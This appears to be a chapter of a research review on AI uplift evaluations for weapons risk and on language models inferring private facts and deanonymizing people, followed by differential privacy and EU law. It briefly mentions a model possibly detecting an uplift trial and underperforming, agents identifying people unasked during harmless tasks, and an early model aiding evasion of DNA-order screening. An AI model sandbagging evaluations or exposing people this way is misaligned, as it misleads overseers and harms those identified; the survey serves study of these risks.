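None of these trials shows how much of the help came from individualization. They compare people who have a model with people who don't, and a model provides both general explanations and answers about the user's own experiment. The fourfold gain on tasks done at a computer could have come entirely from clear general explanations. The modest gain in the laboratory could be the net effect of useful general instructions and bad advice about particular experiments.

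The Active Site trial offers weak evidence for the second possibility. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, which are much the same for everyone, but had trouble getting accurate answers about the particular DNA they had to assemble. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so tailoring may not explain the difference in results.

Uploaded photographs are another clue, because they show the model the user's own work. About 60% of the model group uploaded at least one, and people who uploaded more photographs were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people whose cells were dying had more reason to send photographs, which could have hidden a real benefit.

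The closest design comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third used the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Specialists then graded all the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

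This separates help with making a plan from help with improving a plan the user has already written. The second is closer to individualized help because the model responds to the user's own work. In at least one of the four fields, the two kinds of help had statistically significant effects in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one would have missed the other effect. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day may be due partly to the extra day of work. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the model, let alone the effect of tailoring.

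Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. By that standard, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological field, and a repeat test found none after Amazon added safeguards. The biological plans showed no material uplift, even though graders rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's or better.

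A trial of individualization would need a different comparison. One group could use a model that gives only general explanations, while another used the same model with permission to discuss each participant's own experiment. The difference in their success rates would measure the effect of individualization. The researchers would have to stop people in the first group from presenting their own experiments as hypothetical, as Joan might when asking about a 67-year-old with kidney disease. Otherwise, both groups would soon be getting the same help.

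### Whether help to experts matters more

Most of these trials recruit novices. One objection is that novices are the wrong people to study, because they need so much help that their plans would probably fail even with a very good model, whereas an expert may be stuck on just one problem.

Suppose a novice must complete ten independent steps, with a 50% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 0.6%, which is about six times higher but only half a percentage point more. Now suppose an expert is certain to complete nine of the steps and has a 20% chance at the tenth. If a model raises that chance to 60%, the expert's overall chance only triples, but it rises by 40 percentage points.

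The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. In this example, if a hundred novices tried for every expert who did, the novices would account for slightly more of the additional successes. The answer therefore depends on how many novices and experts would try, which no uplift trial measures, and on how much damage each could do.

Another reply is that experts have less to learn. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new foundational skills. People from neighbouring fields may gain more, because a model can fill the gaps in what they know. Helping specialists troubleshoot could still add to the risk, since that may be all a stuck expert needs.

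The few trials with experts suggest that models help them. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. A later trial, for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, found a clearer effect. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on virology planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans had flaws.

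These were all written tasks. Experts are better able than novices to catch a model's mistakes and carry out its suggestions, so the gap between written and laboratory results may be smaller for them. No published trial appears to have tested this in a laboratory.

### How developers use uplift to set thresholds

AI developers write their biological risk thresholds in terms of uplift. When a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards such as filters and access restrictions. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In 2025, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could do so. It made the same decision about all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

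Anthropic has a threshold for each side of the argument about novices and experts. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists that even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

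Neither company's definition quantifies "meaningfully" or "significantly." The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough sense of scale. Its forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. That uplift is well above 2.62, the top of the range Hong and colleagues estimated for mid-2025 models.

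Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and the company treats this model as though it does. Anthropic judged that the model does not reach CB-2, relying partly on specialists who developed catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

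This scale resembles the line between general knowledge and individualized help, since it starts with textbook facts and moves up through "specific" and "operationally specific" guidance. But it combines how specific an answer is with how hard it would be to get elsewhere, and one can be high when the other is low. Detailed instructions for one piece of equipment might be in its manual, while a general insight about a whole class of organisms could be known to only a handful of people. The top score is based on rarity, so it measures counterfactual impact rather than tailoring.

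Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless purpose. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team used a model, so the exercise compares kinds of expertise and doesn't measure uplift.

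In its separate tests with specialists, Anthropic noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. For now, such errors limit a model's usefulness to novices more than to experts. Three months earlier, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on the previous model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than earlier ones. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

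Decisions based on expert judgment can depend on very few experts. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls expert uplift trials the most relevant evidence about risk, but notes that only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't replicate them. It adds that a model might detect such a trial and perform below its ability.

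Developers therefore rely on automated tests, which are cheaper and faster than trials with people. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for the experts. Models passed the experts long ago, so scoring above them no longer distinguishes new models from one another. The score also does not measure what a person could do with the model.

The newest outside assessment is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. It describes mixed changes from earlier OpenAI models and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio was more concerned about safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The version with every safeguard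 in place had refused them throughout.

Some tests now involve no laboratory work by people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. In Shanghai, researchers have built a real laboratory, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and stepped in when equipment failed, and that its makers didn't test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. But a user of such a laboratory needs less tacit knowledge, and has less need of a chatbot that can troubleshoot their technique, because the machine does the work.

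## How models work out private facts about a person

AI models can work out private facts about people from ordinary text and photographs. Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person, such as age or home city, from other data. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Someone who wants to know where a person lives needs only the model's answer, whereas a novice who gets laboratory advice from a model still has to carry it out by hand.

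### From a hook turn to Melbourne

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn." *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a longer version, in which she also complains about the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. She never states her home city, age or sex.

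A model can match each cue to general knowledge. Hook turns are a traffic manoeuvre used mainly in Melbourne. 34D is a bra size, and most people who buy bras for themselves are women. *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990 and 1991, so a viewer who was in secondary school at the time was probably born in the 1970s. Together, these cues suggest a woman in her late forties who lives in Melbourne. The model can also rank its guesses, placing Melbourne ahead of other Australian cities.

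None of the cues is secret, and the general knowledge is public. As with Joan's ibuprofen, one more fact could overturn the conclusion. The commuter might have watched a repeat or might be a man shopping for his wife. Removing information about the commuter from the model's training data would not prevent the inference, because the model can make it using only the comment and general facts about Melbourne, bras and television.

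### Accuracy on Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues ran the first large study of language models' ability to infer private facts about people from their writing. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine models to infer these attributes from the comments. On the 1,066 labels the researchers were reasonably certain about, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%.

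The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases, while GPT-4 had only the comments. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. A skilled investigator could already have drawn most of these conclusions, but few people would have paid one to read a stranger's ordinary comments.

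The researchers inferred the labels themselves, and the Reddit users never confirmed them. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about attributes the reader had found some evidence for. It doesn't show how often a model would be right about people whose comments reveal little.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by testing its system on 208 Reddit users who had displayed their own age or sex beside their usernames. The system, which used GPT-4o, was right about sex 88.5% of the time and about age 80.8% of the time, counting any age range that included the true age as correct. On invented profiles covering all eight attributes, it scored 86.7%, while a simpler method using the same model scored 88.7%.

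Models' accuracy at inferring private facts depends on how specific the answer has to be. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek were less accurate at predicting people's occupations from 50 tweets when the categories were narrower. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models within a family usually infer more accurately, with some exceptions.

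### From a profile to a name

Each inferred attribute reduces the number of people an account could belong to. If every fact halved the number of candidates, 17 facts would identify one person among 89,000, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Narrowing the class to one member helps someone trying to identify Joan, but it is no use to a doctor estimating her risk.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often models get that far. They used two standard measures:

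precision = correct identifications / all identifications the system makes

recall = correct identifications / all the people it could have identified

A system that names someone only when it is nearly certain can have high precision and low recall.

In their first test, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each profile. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users. It named the wrong person for 25 and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. They had to judge those matches by hand, so those figures are less certain.

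In two larger tests, models searched a fixed list of candidates instead of the open web. In one, they started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News users. In the other, they tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialized ones.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, with web search | 67% | 90% |
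| Interviewed scientists, with web search | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles, 89,000 candidates | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit film fans, 9,781 candidates | 2.8% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method that compares lists of attributes had a recall of only 0.1% at the same precision. In the film test, people who had written more were easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

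People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users' profiles are probably easier to identify than most. A whistleblower who avoids mentioning work would be harder to find. The recall figures therefore probably overstate the danger to careful users, though many pseudonymous users are not especially careful.

Newer models do well even with little information. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the names and asked models to identify the interviewees. The five best configurations, which included the freely downloadable Kimi K3, each identified 47% to 48% of them. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 89% to 97% of the identifications they marked as high-confidence were correct. An attacker can therefore use a model's confidence to decide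 which answers to trust, whereas users of the medical chatbots could not use it to spot wrong answers. The interviewees had all publicized themselves on Reddit and had web pages, so they too were easier targets than most people.

A model may link records to a person without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes did this during harmless tasks. A model may also identify a person without giving their name. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, the share of interviewees the models named fell from 75.1% to 21.6% in a sample of identifiable interviews. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, and 58% of them still included details that set the person apart.

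A stranger can also work in the other direction, from a name to a profile. Starting from a name and an affiliation, the system that Chen and colleagues built assembled a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts in it were accurate. Much of what such a system finds was harmless where it first appeared. In one of their examples, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with her name covered and says it is her first paper. Another post praises the food near campus and reveals her city. The two posts identify her when combined with the conference's published list of accepted papers, which includes authors and universities.

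### Where a photograph was taken

Photographs contain similar cues. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for the addresses of 500 photographs taken in California, including more than 100 staged scenes such as selfies. They counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, the distance that California's privacy law uses. People without special training, who could search the internet, gave precise answers for 6.0% of the photographs, compared with 17.4% for GPT-5 and 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four Claude configurations scored between 3% and 5%, largely because they gave no usable address for at least three-quarters of the photographs.

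*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. The model placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per photograph. Its median error was 9 kilometres, but a few guesses were so far off that the average was 521 kilometres.

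Vegetation and climate helped the model find the right part of the world but not the exact street, because they are the same across thousands of streets. Signs appeared in 69.2% of the photographs it placed within a kilometre, more than any other cue. Several photographs together can also reveal more than a single photograph. When *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) combined three from the same social media post, GPT-5's median error was 2.2 kilometres, although the test was apparently very small.

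### Why most flagged people may not have the trait

An accurate model can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose an insurer has a model read the public posts of 10,000 customers, 5% of whom have kidney disease, and flag those who seem to have it. If the model flags 85% of the customers who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, it flags 425 people correctly and 950 wrongly.

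- Of the 500 customers with kidney disease, it flags 425.
- Of the 9,500 without it, it flags 950.

The insurer now has 1,375 flagged customers, and only 425 of them, or 31%, have kidney disease. As a formula:

P(disease | flag) = (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of disease from 5% to 31%. But a reader told that the model detects 85% of cases might assume that 85% of flagged customers are ill. The insurer could be right more often by acting only on the model's most confident flags. If those flags caught half of the customers with the disease and 1% of those without it, 250 of the 345 flagged customers (72%) would have it.

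The same problem affects deanonymization, because many pseudonymous users have no match in the list an attacker is searching. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate is based on a test that included about 5,000 users with no match, and the method must have made no false matches in the test to reach that precision when matches are so rare. But a method that falsely matches about 6 in 10,000 such users could also make no errors in a test of that size, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its identifications would be correct. The evidence is much stronger for cases where most users do have a match.

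Correct and false inferences harm different people. If Joan is among the 425, the insurer might charge her more because of an illness she chose not to disclose. The 950 might pay more because of an illness they don't have, and if the insurer never explains the price, they can't correct the mistake. Reducing false flags would help them but not Joan, and a model that detected more cases would expose more people like her. When a model infers names and addresses, a mistake may harm someone uninvolved, such as a person who receives threats over someone else's posts.

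### What people expect and accept

People can protect themselves only if they know what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed each of 240 American adults four short texts, each revealing one of eight attributes, and asked which attributes a model could infer. On average, participants recognized the revealed attribute 48% of the time, while choosing at random from the five possible answers would have yielded 40%. They did best with location and worst with occupation, which only 21% recognized. In all, 8% of participants got all four texts right and 14% got none. They did somewhat better on a score that also gave credit for ruling out the other attributes, averaging 0.58 against 0.40 by chance.

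After learning what each text revealed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not concerned about any. But the texts were invented, and participants may have cared less about a fictional commenter's income than about their own.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, instead showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own conversations. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the system had flagged the rest as especially sensitive. Most participants were more curious than upset, and average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

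Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. There were 22 inferences that were inaccurate and uncomfortable. Another 15 were uncomfortable but accurate, including one about legal records related to gender identity, so greater accuracy would not have prevented them. Participants were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, often because they hadn't realized that their earlier messages could support it.

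Participants' views on access depended more on who would receive the inference than on any other factor. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 for the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. The 18 participants were frequent users willing to upload their chat histories, so the sample probably leaves out the people who would object most. The results still suggest that people can accept a chatbot's inferences without agreeing to let others have them.

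### Rewriting text as a defence

Removing revealing words before posting only partly protects people. Standard anonymization software removes names, places, dates and similar details, but it leaves many indirect cues. For example, it would presumably delete "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn," a driving manoeuvre common there. After Staab and colleagues ran such software on the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4 still correctly inferred 55% of locations, down from 86%.

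People have trouble finding the cues that reveal a personal attribute, even when they know which attribute to hide. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to hide it by rewriting the text without changing its meaning. Only 28% of their rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a specialized privacy tool, found something to change in some of the texts. It prevented the inference in 24% of those when it used placeholders and in 12% when it used vaguer wording.

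Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because it usually kept the revealing cue. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better. One text said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise" and personally. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid the writer's level of education, but deleting "career-wise" didn't. ChatGPT's rewrites could also leave cues in. In one, it changed the name of a Munich palace to "a famous palace" but kept the ghost of an executed monarch, and a model still inferred the city. A participant hid the city by changing the detail to the ghost of an executed man at a local ghost-story spot.

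Software could show people which of their posts reveal private facts about them. Khan and colleagues traced inferences about real Reddit users to a median of about 3% of each person's posts, and removing those posts reduced successful inferences far more than removing the same number at random. Editing that many posts is manageable, but other posts may contain the same information, and someone may already have copied the originals.

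The defence also has to work against whichever model an attacker chooses. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cut the accuracy of inferences from real users' text to below 5% for open models. Part of the method doesn't work on closed models, where the reduction was only partial. Ordinary redaction does little against agents that can search the web. Wen and Li masked names, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviewees.

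False details protect privacy better than missing ones. They halved the models' average accuracy in the interviews, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Shi and colleagues found that removing revealing details from photographs reduced the share that GPT-5-mini could locate to within a kilometre from 17.0% to 10.9%. Replacing them with details that suggested a particular false location reduced it to 2.5%. A convincing false clue protects the photographer but could send a stalker to somebody else's street.

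Rewriting a message to hide a private fact is least useful when the answer depends on that fact. If Joan asks a chatbot about her sore knee without mentioning her kidney disease, it might tell her that she can take six ibuprofen tablets a day. She has to disclose the disease to get a safe answer, so her privacy depends on what the company does with that information.

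## When learning from statistics becomes a privacy violation

A careless company can expose one user's private information even if it publishes only statistics, which are general knowledge. Suppose a clinic reports 212 kidney patients on Monday and 213 on Tuesday, and Joan Pritchard was the only patient to join in between. Anyone who knows when she joined can compare the two counts and learn that she has kidney disease.

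Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of when a published result is general enough to avoid violating anyone's privacy. It is the most exact definition so far of the line between general knowledge and facts about one person. Some lawyers and philosophers think it leaves out most of what people have reason to fear.

### A limit on what one record can change

The definition compares two databases that are identical except that one contains Joan's record and the other doesn't. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls a procedure *M* ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases *D* and *D*′ and every set of results *S*,

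Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

- *M* turns a database into a published result and makes some random choices along the way.
- *D* and *D*′ differ in at most one person's record. Either of them can be the one that contains it.
- *S* is any set of results that somebody might care about, such as all the results that would lead an insurer to raise Joan's premium.
- Pr is a probability, and the only source of chance is the randomness in *M*.
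- e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the publisher chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose the results of a study that leaves out Joan's record have a 5% chance of leading her insurer to raise her premium. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including her record can raise that chance to at most about 5.5% (5% × 1.105). It also can't lower the chance below about 4.5%, because the formula also holds with the two databases swapped. These limits hold whatever else the insurer knows about her, as long as it learns nothing from the study except the published results.

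The clinic could meet the definition by adding random noise to its counts. Because one patient changes a count by at most one, the standard method for ε = 0.1 adds or subtracts about 10 on average. The clinic might then publish 205 on Monday and 221 on Tuesday, and the difference would reveal very little about Joan. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000, but it would make a count of 12 useless.

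Each new statistic about the same people weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Twenty statistics at 0.1 each can bring the total to 2, and the 5% chance could then rise to about 37%. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question," partly because these losses accumulate over a lifetime of studies. NIST, the American standards agency, says that large technology companies and the U.S. Census Bureau already use differential privacy, and it has published guidelines for judging vendors' claims about it. The definition guarantees only a limit on how far one record can shift the probabilities, and with a large ε that limit is almost worthless, so it does not support a vendor's claim that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

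### The smoker who stayed out of the study

In Dwork's example, a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and the insurer of a smoker called Mary raises her premium. Mary also benefits, because the finding leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. The insurer would have raised her premium whether or not she took part in the study, so Dwork attributes the harm to the finding and not to her participation. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part.

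Differential privacy protects the data about individuals that researchers use to produce general knowledge. It doesn't restrict anyone from applying that knowledge to facts they get elsewhere, so anyone who sees Mary light a cigarette can apply findings about smokers to her. Likewise, a language model trained with differential privacy could still infer that a commuter who mentioned a hook turn is in Melbourne.

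In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed a definition without this gap. Under it, published statistics disclose something about a person if they let somebody determine a fact about that person more accurately than would be possible without them (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*). By that standard, the smoking study disclosed Mary's cancer risk. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this comparison makes every general finding a privacy violation. A medical researcher could comply only by publishing nothing useful.

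### Surnames, addresses and the 2020 census

The two ideas of privacy conflicted when the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues, who were studying its effect on how electoral districts are drawn, used the Bureau's trial data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They combined how common each voter's surname is in different racial and ethnic groups with the makeup of the voter's block. The predictions seemed as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

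In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that the system had worked as intended, preserving a pattern in the population while hiding individual census responses. They compared the prediction to telling a 40-year-old smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer, which scientists could have inferred before he was born. They wrote that counting this as a breach would be "to define science to be a privacy attack."

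This is a convincing defence of the Census Bureau. The method would predict a voter's race almost equally well if she had never returned her census form, so the Bureau hasn't betrayed her confidence. Bun and colleagues are less convincing when they add that the prediction "is not about the individual" because it would change if she moved or changed her name. A diagnosis also changes when the symptoms do, and it is still about the patient. The table of surnames and blocks is general knowledge, but a campaign makes an individualized inference when it looks up one voter in the table and decides not to knock on her door, so any complaint she has is against the campaign.

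### Objections to the inference itself

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, aim their proposal at whoever applies the statistics. They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data that companies collect, but very little over how companies evaluate it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data. They draw partly on two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In *YS* (2014), the court held that the Dutch government's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself the applicant's personal data, so the applicant had no right to see it under data protection law. In *Nowak* (2017), the court accepted that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but the right to correct data did not let him correct his wrong answers.

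The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify its use of that kind of data, the relevance of the inference to its purpose, and the reliability of the data and methods. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

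The insurer that had a model look for signs of kidney disease in its customers' posts would have to explain why posts are an acceptable basis for a premium, why kidney disease matters to the policy, and why it acts on flags that are mostly wrong. Acting only on the model's most confident flags would improve its answer about reliability but not the other two. Predictions about the future may be unreliable more often. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) states its result in its title, but adds that better data and methods may change that result.

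The proposal's weak point is the word "acceptable," because whether an insurer should be allowed to read its customers' posts can't be decided with statistics. Wachter and Mittelstadt also concede that the right would have to coexist with trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business.

In *Predictive privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff objects to moving from a statistical finding about many people to a prediction about one of them. He calls the distance between the two the "prediction gap." On his account, a company violates someone's predictive privacy if it predicts sensitive information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. This can happen even if the company learned the pattern entirely from other people's data.

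For Mühlhoff, this makes privacy a collective matter. If several thousand kidney patients let a supermarket study their shopping, it can look for patterns from their purchases in Joan's. Differential privacy makes each patient's contribution negligible, so each has good reason to feel safe about joining. But their combined data still lets the supermarket predict Joan's illness without asking her.

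Bun and colleagues could accept much of this. They were defending a view about what a publisher owes the people in its data, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Mühlhoff are concerned with what a company owes the people it judges. An insurer could use only differentially private statistics and still treat Joan unfairly.

### Red cabs and green cabs

An older question is whether it is unfair to judge someone on statistics alone, and philosophers have mostly discussed it with courtroom examples. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a case in which a taxi runs a woman off the road at night. She can see only that it is a taxi. Red Cab owns six in ten of the town's taxis and Green Cab owns the rest, so Red Cab is more likely than not responsible. That meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case, yet most people feel that a court shouldn't make Red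 Cab pay.

Thomson argues that individualized evidence has an appropriate causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. If a witness reports a red taxi, the taxi's colour presumably caused the report. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection. It would have been the same if a green taxi had been responsible, so a court that relied on fleet size alone would be right only by luck.

Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) argues in reply that all evidence depends on generalizations. Jurors believe a witness because they think people usually get such things right. Suppose this witness can tell red from green at night only 55% of the time. Her report meets Thomson's causal test, but on its own it is less reliable than the fleet count, and a court that always preferred such witnesses to statistics would make more mistakes.

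Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, share the unease about bare statistics but argue that it matters legally because of incentives. If courts held Red Cab liable for every accident involving an unidentified taxi, Red Cab would pay however carefully its drivers drove, and Green Cab would never pay. This reason applies to insurance better than Thomson's does. A higher premium for smokers gives Mary a reason to quit, whereas Joan can do nothing about a higher premium for 67-year-olds.

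Evidence that is individualized in Thomson's sense may answer a complaint about stereotyping, but it doesn't answer a complaint about intrusion. An insurer might infer Joan's kidney disease from her age and postcode. That evidence would be the same if her kidneys were healthy, so she can object that the insurer has judged her by her neighbours. If the insurer instead infers the disease from her posts about swollen ankles and low-potassium recipes, the inference is individualized, because the disease caused the posts. This is fairer as a judgment about Joan, but she would mind it more because it exposes something she had kept to herself.

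### What data reveal under European law

European law mostly supports the critics' view. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data "revealing" a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to data from which someone could infer these sensitive facts.

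In *OT* (2022), Lithuania wanted to publish officials' declarations of interests, which named their spouses or partners. The court held that these names counted as sensitive data because they can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction." It added in *Meta Platforms* (2023) that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. The protection therefore covers both the customers with kidney disease and the healthy ones whom the insurer wrongly flagged.

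*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The court treated the orders as health data even though customers needed no prescription and might have been buying for somebody else. In the court's view, a German who orders ibuprofen online has disclosed health data because the order probably indicates something about her own health.

The court has not said how probable the inference must be. Verfassungsblog (2025) observes that with AI, almost anything can become relevant. If a model can detect kidney disease from recipes, then recipes might be health data, and the protected category grows whenever models improve. Companies may be unable to follow a rule that covers nearly all data, and regulators may not enforce it.

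The court has also strengthened people's position since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's probability of repaying a loan, if a lender draws strongly on that figure. The GDPR's limits on such decisions therefore apply to the agency even when the lender decides whether to grant the loan. A 2025 ruling about another credit agency, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how their data was used in an automated decision. These rulings help people understand and contest a score, but they don't require a company to justify an inference before drawing it.

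### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to reversing the rule on indirect data while preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) reports that a leaked draft would have kept special protection only for data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. According to PYMNTS, the draft excluded information obtained through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction," which is similar to the court's wording in *OT*.

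The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones, notices that one of them keeps visiting a health clinic at lunchtime, and infers a health condition. Under the draft, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it on file for decisions about promotion. Workers who disclosed a condition on a form would have had more protection than workers whose employer inferred it.

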